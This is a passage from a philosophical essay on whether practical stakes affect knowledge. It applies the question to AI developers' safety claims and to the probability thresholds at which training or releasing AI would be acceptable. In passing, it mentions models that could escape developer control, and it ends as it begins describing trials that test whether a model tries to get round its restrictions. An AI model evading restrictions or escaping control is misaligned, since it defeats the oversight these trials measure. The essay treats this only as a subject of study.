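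They also have a fallback if a critic can't accept that stakes affect knowledge. Only the first of the four steps mentions knowledge, so someone who rejects that step and keeps the other three still has to conclude that stakes affect which claims a person may use as reasons for believing other things.

### Knowing and keeping quiet

Most purists reject premise 1. Reed imagines taking part in an experiment on stress and memory. The experimenter asks when Julius Caesar was born. Reed gets a jelly bean for a right answer, a horrible electric shock for a wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. He remembers that it was 100 BC, but he isn't sure enough to risk the shock. He says nothing, but thinks, "I know it's 100 BC." If he is right about that, a person can know something without being entitled to act on it.

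He then adds a second game, played at the same time, in which the same answer would win $1,000 and a mistake would bring a slap on the wrist. The player should now answer in the second game but stay silent in the first. By Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, he both knows and doesn't know the date. Fantl and McGrath avoid the contradiction, since on their principle he can answer in the second game without knowing. But they have to say that he doesn't know the date at all, because of the shock he risks in the first game.

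On Reed's own account, knowledge comes in degrees. A person needs some minimum of evidence to know a thing at all, and above that minimum she can know it better or worse. A climber may know that her gear is sound and still be foolish to go up without making certain. When people say that Hannah doesn't know about the bank, Reed thinks they usually mean that she doesn't know well enough for her purpose. Other purists look to psychology. Jennifer Nagel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), notes that we expect people with a lot at stake to look into a matter more carefully before making up their minds. When Hannah has a bill due and hasn't checked, readers may suspect that she is being hasty or hasn't really made up her mind.

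Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, uses a terrible bet to argue that purism has an awkward consequence. Blaise has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. A supernatural visitor offers him a bet that will give an infant somewhere one second of pure joy if the date is right, but make all of humanity suffer for ever if it is wrong. Blaise can't bear to deprive the infant, so he takes the bet, and since the date is right, nobody suffers. Weatherson thinks most philosophers who write about such cases would say that Blaise knew the date and was still wrong to bet.

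He then asks how Chamari, a sensible person, would explain turning down the bet. She would say it was too risky, because the battle might not have been in 1415. But if she knows the date, she should also be willing to say that the battle was in 1415. She would then be saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been. A purist can accept this odd sentence, or deny that knowing something entitles a person to say it, and Weatherson finds neither option attractive.

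Weatherson thinks purists can plausibly explain what Blaise did wrong, so he prefers a different example. Anisa plays a game in which she wins $50 if she picks one of two sentences and correctly says whether it is true. The sentences are that two plus two is four and that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She chooses the battle and wins. Her choice was slightly irrational, because books and memories are sometimes wrong and she gained nothing by taking the risk. Yet if she knew the date, she knew that either sentence would win her $50, so it is hard to say what her mistake was. Weatherson concludes that she stopped knowing the date when the game began. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but says that every alternative is too: she never knew the date, her choice was sensible, or it can be irrational to do what you know will turn out best.

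### Whether high stakes defeat a reason

Purists can also describe these cases in terms of *defeat*, where one reason outweighs or cancels another. They might say that the shipowner knows his ship is sound and so has a reason to send her out, but that the danger to the emigrants defeats that reason. Fantl and McGrath reply that nobody could do this weighing in earnest. The owner would have to tell himself that the ship is seaworthy, which is a reason to sail, but that there is a serious risk she isn't, which is a stronger reason to stay in port. People often weigh a fact against a chance, such as the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the chance of rain, but it sounds absurd to weigh a fact against the chance that it is false.

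People do say things like "the ice is thick enough, but I'd better not walk on it, just in case." Fantl and McGrath suggest that the speakers are wavering. They may say the first half tentatively and then find they can't stand by it, or they may be preparing to regret staying off the ice if it turns out to have been fine.

Reed agrees that nobody reasons like the imaginary owner, but he doesn't think this shows that the owner lacks knowledge. He thinks that once we start to worry that a claim is false, we stop using it as a reason and use its probability instead, whether or not we know the claim is true. This already happens when little is at stake, if someone combines so many known claims that their small risks of error add up, as they did in the regulator's 1,000 safety claims. Fantl and McGrath accept this, which weakens their position, because even on their view a person can't use what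 she knows in every piece of reasoning.

### Whose stakes count

The encyclopedia describes a case from Stewart Cohen in which people judge what someone else knows. Mary and John are at Los Angeles airport, considering a flight to New York. They need to know whether it stops in Chicago, where they have a very important business contact to meet. They hear someone ask a passenger called Smith, who looks at his itinerary and says he knows it does. Mary and John worry about misprints and late schedule changes, agree that Smith doesn't really know, and decide to ask the airline.

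Stanley thinks that what matters is the stakes of the person with the belief. If little depends on the stop for Smith, then Smith knows, and Mary and John are wrong about him. *Contextualists* such as Cohen and DeRose think that Smith and his critics all speak the truth, because "know" works rather like "flat". Someone who calls Kansas flat because it has no mountains needn't disagree with someone who says it isn't flat because there is a small rise ahead. Similarly, the standard for "know" depends on what the speaker has at stake or the doubts she has in mind. McKenna argues that an account based on the speaker's interests deals better than Stanley's with some cases in which the speaker and the person she is talking about are in different practical situations.

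Contextualists claim that the meaning of "know" varies with context, but critics doubt that it behaves like other words of that kind. Two people arguing about whether Kansas is flat will stop once they see that one means "without mountains" and the other "without any hills at all". Many people who hear the contextualist explanation of the airport case still think that either Smith or Mary must be wrong. Timothy Williamson and Hawthorne have also objected that contextualism would make information harder to pass on. An engineer planning a small demonstration might correctly write in a memo that "we know the filter works", and the same words might be false when the chief executive read them out at a public hearing. That may count against contextualism as an account of how people learn from each other, but memos can mislead in this way.

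### Stakes and practical adequacy

Charity Anderson and Hawthorne think that defenders of encroachment have conflated two ideas. One is that knowledge depends on the stakes, which Anderson and Hawthorne measure by how much a person could come to regret a decision. The other is that a person knows only what is *practically adequate* for her, meaning that being certain of it would not change what she should do.

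An example with numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose Hannah would lose $1,000 if she came back on Saturday to a closed bank, that she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of this, and that queueing now would be as bad as losing $50. She should go home, because her expected loss from doing so is only $20. The claim that the bank will be open is practically adequate for her. Now suppose that she can also find out by making a free phone call. She still stands to lose $1,000 if she goes home and the bank is closed, but she should phone first, so the claim is no longer adequate. If knowledge requires practical adequacy, being able to phone means that she no longer knows the bank will be open.

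It looks even stranger when a person gains knowledge in this way. According to Fantl and McGrath, Anderson and Hawthorne describe a man who shouldn't rely on the bank being open on Saturday until he learns that queueing on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party. He should then take the chance, but he can hardly have found out from this when the bank is open. A developer would be in a similar position if it could come to know that its model was safe because the next safety test had become more expensive.

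Fantl and McGrath reply that they claimed only that a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge in some pairs of cases, not that higher stakes always make it harder to know. They have also dropped their 2002 definition of relying on something, which was in terms of practical adequacy. They now think that if you know a thing, your evidence for it is good enough for it to be among your reasons. The father with the party to attend does not meet this condition. He is taking a gamble worth taking, and he can't simply assume that the bank will be open. This seems a good answer to the birthday case, and it would also stop the developer from gaining knowledge by raising the price of its tests.

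It doesn't remove every case of this kind. Suppose a traveller doesn't know whether a train stops where she has an important interview, and then hears that the interview is off. Fantl and McGrath accept that she may now know, unless something else explains why she doesn't. They point out that purists also have to let people regain knowledge quickly. Someone who knows that a politician is honest might lose that knowledge when hackers release damaging emails and regain it on hearing that the emails were forged, which also feels oddly easy. The comparison is limited, though, because only the forgery is a discovery about the evidence.

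Reed gives an example in which losing and regaining knowledge as the stakes change is expensive. A reliable broker tells him that a stock will rise, and he moves a quarter of his savings into it, then another, then another. When she offers to move the last quarter, she mentions that he would then have everything in one stock. The stakes are now too high for him to know that it will rise, so he tells her to sell all of it. With nothing invested, he knows again that it will rise, so he buys again, and the broker charges a fee for every transaction. A sensible client would stop at three quarters, and he could decide to do so by considering how much he might lose, without asking whether he still knew that the stock would rise.

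### Where the line falls

Anyone who thinks that people can know something without being certain of it has to say how strong the evidence must be. Philosophers call this the threshold problem. Any particular figure seems arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 95 per cent should be enough and 94 per cent not. Encroachment seems to offer a principled answer by requiring evidence strong enough to act on.

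In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (2008), Jessica Brown argued against the idea that knowledge is the standard for reasoning about what to do. In *Impurism, Practical Reasoning, and the Threshold Problem* (2014), she argued that encroachment does not solve the threshold problem. Its defenders have to say which decisions determine how much evidence knowledge requires, and Brown rejects two possible answers. The first counts only the decisions to which a particular claim is relevant. A developer's staff would then need different amounts of evidence for different claims, so they might know several minor facts about a model but not know what plainly followed from them, because only the conclusion mattered to the release. The second lets the gravest decision a person faces set the standard for everything she believes. A surgeon in the middle of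 a dangerous operation would then not know where she had left her car.

Philosophers have proposed different explanations of how stakes could affect knowledge. One is that believing a claim means having a credence above some threshold, which rises with the stakes. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014), instead treat belief as a disposition to rely on a claim, that is, to treat it as true automatically when reasoning. On this view, if Hannah plans her weekend around the bank being open without considering the alternative, she believes it will be open. This habit is useful because nobody can work through every possibility before every decision. But when a missed payment would ruin her, the same evidence may no longer make the habit reasonable, and if her belief is no longer reasonable, she doesn't know that the bank will be open.

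Ross and Schroeder add that the disposition is defeasible, meaning a person can have it and still sometimes override it. This helps the purist with the case of Blaise. Someone could go on believing the battle was in 1415 and rely on the date in conversation and essays, but stop and think when a stranger stakes the human race on it. A company's habits are harder to interrupt. Once the staff treat a model as safe, they stop watching it closely, and it would take some event to make them start again. Clifford had a similar worry about the shipowner, whose comfortable belief made him unfit to inspect his own ship.

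### When other people bear the cost

Hannah would suffer from her own mistake, whereas the insurers would pay Clifford's shipowner if his ship sank. If only the believer's own interests affect how much evidence knowledge requires, he needs less evidence to know that his ship is sound than an owner who is sailing with his family. If the requirement depends instead on what a person cares about, a callous owner needs less evidence than a kind one. Reed mocks a similar consequence, that a man could truly say of his wife, "If she really loved me, she wouldn't know that I cheated on her."

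Fantl and McGrath avoid the problem with the shipowner by counting the emigrants' lives among his stakes. Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss and Rima Basu, argue more generally that the moral costs of a mistake can affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge, a view called *moral encroachment*. In a typical example, a guest at a club sees a Black man in the lobby and assumes from the statistics that he works there. Even if most of the Black men in the building are on the staff, she may wrong him by assuming this, and a defender of moral encroachment can say that she needed better evidence than the statistics to be justified. On this view, a company could not know that its model was safe just because it had good insurance and a limited liability clause.

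Many philosophers suspect that moral considerations are the wrong kind of reason for belief. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon was hollow, you would have a reason to try to believe it, but no reason to think it true. In a similar example from Fantl and McGrath, you might have a moral duty to trust a close friend who is on trial for murder, whatever the evidence. But if the evidence against him were decisive, nobody could criticize you for believing him guilty on too little evidence.

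Defenders of encroachment can answer that stakes affect how much evidence a person needs but are never themselves evidence for or against a claim. Douglas says the same about values in science. This answer deals with the hollow moon, but it raises the question of whether the harm done by waiting can reduce the evidence needed. If patients would die waiting for a cure while a model was delayed, a company might say that it needed less evidence than usual to know that the model was safe. That looks like the shipowner's reasoning again. A defender of encroachment could reply that nobody has to believe either that a model is safe or that it isn't, so the company can suspend judgment while the evidence is poor. But the company can't put off the decision in the same way, because patients go without the cure while it waits. Their deaths therefore bear on what it should do, even if they don't affect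 whether it knows that the model is safe.

### "We know this model is safe"

Suppose a company has two new products. One is a spelling checker for schools. The other is a general model that can write and run software by itself, and might help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control. Testers have used each for two weeks without problems, and a spokeswoman says of each, "We know that it is safe."

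One problem with the second statement is that the evidence for it is weaker. A spelling checker can only do a few things, and two weeks of testing will cover most of them, but the model may be able to do things that none of the testers thought to ask for. To isolate the effect of the stakes, suppose that the evidence supported a credence of 99 per cent in both cases. An error about the spelling checker would mean that some children hand in essays with wrong words in them, whereas an error about the model could kill a great many people.

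Fantl and McGrath could say that the company knows the spelling checker is safe but doesn't know that the model is. Reed could say that if 99 per cent is above the minimum for knowledge, the company knows both things equally well, but that what it knows about the model isn't good enough to act on. A contextualist would ask who was speaking, and to whom. None of these views implies that the company may release the model. The purist can object to the release because an expected-value calculation includes the 1 per cent chance of mass death whether or not the company knows that the model is safe.

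This agreement arises because the argument for encroachment starts from the premise that Hannah may not rely on the bank being open when the bill is due, and infers that she doesn't know it will be. A purist who rejects premise 1 blocks the inference without denying premise 2. To conclude that the company may go ahead, someone would have to say that the company knows the model is safe and that knowledge is always enough to act on. Weatherson calls people who reason like this epistemicists, and they would also have to say that Blaise made a rational bet.

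Encroachment would make more difference to what the company may say. Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several objections, including that something weaker than knowledge is enough. If Williamson is right and encroachment is true, the company should not tell the public that its model is safe, although it may say so about the spelling checker on evidence that is no stronger. It would also be false for the company to say "We know that it is safe", even if the model never hurt anyone.

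The company could instead say there is a 99 per cent chance that the model is safe. But this claim might also be wrong, and Fantl and McGrath note that it is just as absurd to weigh a claim about chances against the serious risk that it is false. If the true figure could easily be 90 per cent, and the decision to release depends on which it is, the company doesn't know that the figure is 99. It may still know what its testers did and saw, and it can report that.

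On Reed's view, the company might truthfully say that it knows the model is safe while declining to release it. But he expects listeners to take "know" to mean knowing well enough for the decision they face. A purist can therefore criticise the spokeswoman for misleading people, while a defender of encroachment would say she had told them something false, though the difference would matter little to a hospital that had relied on her.

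If pragmatic encroachment is true, the company could also reverse a statement about safety without either version being false. Suppose it truthfully tells a hundred supervised trial users that it knows the model is safe. When it then plans to offer the same model to everyone, the stakes are higher, so it could truthfully say that it doesn't know whether the model is safe, even though it has learned nothing new. Reporters would want to know what went wrong in the trial, even though nothing did.

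## How improbable catastrophe must be

Jeffrey's skater was using a *risk threshold*, a probability of disaster above which she should stay ashore. If a soaking was as bad as an afternoon's skating was good, she should have skated as long as the chance of falling in was below one in two. If a soaking was ten times as bad, the chance had to be below one in eleven, about 9 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to someone deciding whether to train or release an AI system. Call the probability of catastrophe p, the gain if all goes well G, and the loss in a catastrophe L, measuring both against not proceeding. The expected value of proceeding is (1 − p)G − pL, which is above zero only if

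p < G / (G + L)

Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good. The expected benefit then outweighs the expected harm only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A company that is 99 per cent sure its general model is safe still has a 1 per cent doubt, about ten times that threshold.

Measuring G and L against not proceeding changes both. The gain from releasing a new model is only what it adds to existing models. If a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, a company may argue that its own release adds hardly any risk. Every company can make this argument about the others, and then none holds back. For a government that can stop all of them, the relevant L is the whole catastrophe.

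### A small risk taken many times

If each training run carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 runs safely is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5 per cent. That leaves about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk for 100 runs at 0.1 per cent, each run could carry a risk of only about one in 100,000.

Whether a 9.5 per cent risk is too high depends on what the runs achieve. If each run brings its own gain of G, the gains add up along with the risks, and the series can still be worthwhile. But if a developer justifies every run by the same cures that AI will eventually bring, it is counting those cures a hundred times. In that case, the threshold of 0.1 per cent applies to the series as a whole.

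The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If the 0.1 per cent reflects doubt about one assumption shared by every run, such as that a certain training method produces honest models, 100 runs may be hardly more dangerous than one. This is less reassuring when each model is more capable than the last, because the method might work for the first 50 and fail for the next.

### When it pays to wait

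So far the alternative to going ahead has been never going ahead. Usually a developer can also wait and make the system safer. Suppose waiting costs D and lowers the risk from p0 to p1. Going ahead now is worth G − p0(G + L), which is the earlier formula rearranged, and going ahead later is worth G − p1(G + L) − D. So it pays to wait when

(p0 − p1)(G + L) > D

If L is 1,000 times G and a year's delay would lose a twentieth of G, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.005 percentage points. A system with a 0.05 per cent risk is well below the threshold of 0.1 per cent, but that means only that going ahead now is better than never doing so. If a year's work would bring the risk down to 0.04 per cent, the developer should still wait, because the reduction is worth about twice what the delay loses. A year's testing might also show that the original estimate was wrong,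 which is a further reason to wait.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated the monetary value of such reductions. Americans' choices about risky jobs and products imply a value of roughly $10 million per life saved. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

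### What faster growth would be worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) also takes the benefits of AI seriously. He imagines a technology that raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. He gives extinction a value of zero, so L is all the welfare that people would have had without the technology, and his cut-off is the same G/(G + L).

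How improbable catastrophe must be depends mostly on how much people gain from being richer when they are already well off. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to about 35 per cent. Under two other common assumptions, in which each doubling adds less than the one before, the cut-off falls to 4.9 per cent or 1.9 per cent. At these cut-offs, the loss from catastrophe is about 19 or 52 times the gain from success, respectively.

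The first of these more cautious assumptions puts a ceiling on welfare. If a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6 units, infinite wealth could raise its value only to 7. If AI brought infinite wealth immediately, the gain would be 1 and the loss in a catastrophe would be 6, so the threshold risk would be one in seven. But people would also get richer without AI, which makes the gain smaller and the loss larger, so Jones's threshold is one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent.

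The cut-offs are much higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. If AI halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cautious cut-offs of 4.9 and 1.9 per cent would rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent.

Jones warns that he is not trying to settle whether to shut AI down, and an example in the paper shows why. The example assumes that the risk of extinction builds up for as long as the AI runs, and that every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but at 2 per cent a year they should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures, and it is hard to see how anyone today could tell which is closer to the truth.

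### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the risks of AI a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now argues for accepting high risks. He thinks building AI that far outperforms humans is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which people often compare it, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

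His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would risk 40 years to gain 1,360, so it would raise life expectancy if the probability of catastrophe were below 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. If the gain were only 20 years, the threshold would still be one in three.

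The 97 per cent threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the acceptable risk is often far lower. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. By his formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which would take about nine years if it started at 50 per cent. Another year's research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived long lives, so the delay would lose about as many lives as it saved.

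If research halved the risk every year, they should wait until the risk fell to about 3 per cent, which would take four years from the same start. If research cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because waiting would make little difference. Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he recommends building it quickly and then being prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it widely. He notes that old, ill and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable ones, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long.

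Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous countries, or a pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Computing power might also build up during a pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI afterwards. These are useful objections to the waiting formula. A badly run pause could leave the risk higher than before, so delay won't necessarily produce a lower p1.

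The weakest part of the argument is how it counts years. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus. Someone who counted only expected years would accept it. He shows that some aversion to such gambles lengthens the best delay without greatly changing the results, but a person who mainly wanted to live out a normal life would be much more cautious.

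The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he should be fairly impatient for superintelligence. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that the race to build it threatens his prospects of reaching 65, and he calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in the present circumstances. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, however, Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. He says in the forum version that he set aside an analysis that would include everyone else, and that it might never get done.

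### Counting people who don't exist yet

Jones points out that an individual faces the same danger whether 10 per cent of people are certain to die or there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will. People who count future generations think the second is far worse, because humanity could recover from the first, but if everyone died, nobody would be born afterwards.

Including future generations makes L much larger and makes delay matter less by comparison. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, and a delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worthwhile even if it lasted ten million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right for this reason.

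Jones reaches a similar conclusion when he gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't make people live longer, the acceptable risk of extinction falls to zero, because no finite gain in welfare is worth risking an endless future. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. In his simpler case with a fixed number of births each year, a 50 per cent risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI doubled the length of every life from now on.

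This surprising result compares using AI now with never using it. If the same technology would be available in 50 years at a much lower risk, later generations would still get their longer lives, and waiting would mainly harm people who died in the meantime. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced any further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, the model favoured a pause in some cases where it hadn't before.

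People who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what to do because they give different weight to future people. Someone who cares only about people alive today may accept a 19 per cent risk of catastrophe to save them from ageing, while someone who gives future people equal weight should keep waiting as long as delay reduces the total risk of extinction even slightly.

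### Three in a million

Six years after Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, the American novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, the physicist who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory. She reported that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of the explosion destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. She also reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the scientists continued. They carried out the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945.

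A threshold of three in a million would mean that destroying the earth was about 333,000 times as bad as a successful bomb was good. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

The three-in-a-million figure is doubtful because it comes from a novelist's account of a conversation 14 years after the test, and no known wartime calculation produces it. The physicists had asked whether burning nitrogen in the air could release energy faster than the fire lost it. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that it could not, though they thought more work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, later rejected the figure and said such a fire was simply impossible.

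Compton's 1956 memoir also fits badly with the story. He wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind, which suggests that he would have accepted no risk at all. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the test, so waiting no longer risked a Nazi victory. But Buck's account does describe a sensible procedure, in which someone sets the limit before seeing the result.

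### Numbers for AI

Sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set theirs. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

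Such figures can be compared only in the same units. A 0.1 per cent risk over a 90-day training run is about one in two million per hour, nearly 500 times the aviation limit for losing a single aircraft.

Koessler and colleagues did not propose a number for AI. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on directly, and that companies would be tempted to produce low ones. They recommended that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would take a model past that level, and then test for those abilities. For example, a company might accept an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. Analysts might estimate that a model that summarises textbooks would add 0.001 points, and that one that corrects failed experiments as well as an expert would add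 0.05. The company would then need stronger safeguards for the second model. Testers would only have to find out whether a model could correct experiments that well, although the choice of that ability as the threshold would still depend on the analysts' estimates.

They also thought that setting a limit in advance would make it harder for companies to persuade themselves that whatever risk they faced was acceptable. But they wanted the limit to inform decisions rather than settle them, at least until estimates improved.

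In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, drew on existing policies and two workshops with people from companies, universities, government and campaign groups. They recommended comparing a model's risks with those people would face without it, setting stricter limits on the probability of more severe harms, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They considered harms such as mass discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They wanted "good, not perfect" thresholds soon but gave no definitive probabilities, so a developer would still have to decide how improbable each harm must be.

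The most detailed attempt to derive numbers is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). For cyberattacks, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without AI. Suppose attackers would otherwise make 1,000 attempts a year to cripple a large company, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a model raised this to 1,500 attempts and doubled the chance of success, expected harm would be $3 billion, of which AI would have added $2 billion. The paper then counts less harm if the developer restricts access to the model, and potentially more if it publishes the weights.

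They compare such results with the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. They admit the comparison is awkward, because the law counts damage from a single incident, while their estimate of damage from existing cybercrime covers a whole year. That estimate is about $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a model that increased the damage by only 0.2 per cent would add $1 billion a year. The same $1 billion would be an increase of 1 per cent at the low end of the range and 0.1 per cent at the high end.

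Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for the cyber model as illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a defensible number. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up progress beyond the existing trend. An auditor could check their method, but its current results don't measure the risk.

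Most companies' thresholds still lack probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help towards a biological weapon, identify the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy a score of zero on whether it states in numbers how much risk the developer would tolerate. That developer defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say how high a probability of such harm it would accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes public deliberation about acceptable failure rates, like the expert process that produced aviation's figure of one in a billion. However, aviation had a long record of accidents to learn from, and many uses of AI have no such record.

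### If the loss has no limit

The formula doesn't help if human extinction is infinitely bad, as some people think it is. If L is infinite, G/(G + L) is zero, so any chance of extinction would rule out going ahead. But holding back also carries some chance of extinction, perhaps from a war or from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Both options then have an infinitely bad expected value, so comparing those values doesn't show which is better.

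In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people who reason this way about extinction will always put it ahead of every other problem.

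Infinite gains cause the same problem in reverse. In Jones's model, if welfare has no ceiling and AI brings infinite wealth, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and prefers assumptions that put a ceiling on welfare. Anyone who agrees with him has reason to be just as suspicious of infinite losses.

One way to keep the idea that nothing matters as much as extinction is to choose whichever option makes extinction least probable and use other benefits only to break ties. This rule does give an answer, but a harsh one, since it would require people to give up all modern medicine if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

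L is more plausibly enormous but finite, because a finite number of people living finite lives can lose only a finite amount, even counting everyone who might ever live. If L is a billion times G, the threshold is one in a billion, and no one could show that an AI system met it. But a developer can still compare the risks of different options. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point and expose humanity to a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from something else. The developer should wait, even if L were ten times larger.

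### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell which side of it a system is on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are only guesses, far too unreliable to guide government policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts with the help of physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI develops or how people will govern it.

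Guesses about the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38 per cent, and at least a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade each other.

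It is also hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With one standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates very small risks can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting.

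Disagreement among forecasters is a serious problem only when their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and most of the experts and the forecasters gave a higher figure. If the threshold is Jones's 4.9 per cent, the median estimate in each group was below it, but at least a quarter of the AI experts gave higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that all the estimates may be too high, and the tournament's results don't rule that out.

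Another limitation of these forecasts is that they estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, after whatever precautions people take, whereas the threshold formula requires the chance that a particular decision by a developer or regulator will cause a catastrophe. A reader of the essay similarly argued that a government can't tell from a forecast how much a given policy would change the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would work for a range of risks and would still do some good if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and probably harmful. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a good policy should also hold up if the risk is high. This seems right, because a government that lets a company go ahead is also acting on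 a view about the risk, even if it never states a probability.

Their strongest point is that governments have to justify restrictions to the people whose freedom they limit, and a guess is a poor justification. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who had no chance to reject its guess.

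## How much investigation the estimate must rest on

Two developers can both put a risk at 0.1 per cent, one after long testing and the other on a hunch. The threshold formula gives the same result for both, because it uses only the probability. The English economist John Maynard Keynes suspected that the amount of evidence might matter too. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he described probability as the degree of belief that a body of knowledge makes it rational to hold. New evidence can raise that degree, lower it, or leave it unchanged if the points for and against cancel out. In each case the amount of relevant evidence grows, and Keynes called this amount the *weight* of the argument. He admitted that he wasn't sure how much importance to attach to it.

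### The same estimate from trials and from a hunch

Suppose two developers, Ruth and Omar, each want to know how often a model will try to get round its restrictions when doing a certain kind of task. A trial is one such task, done under close watch, and the model fails if it tries to get round its restrictions.

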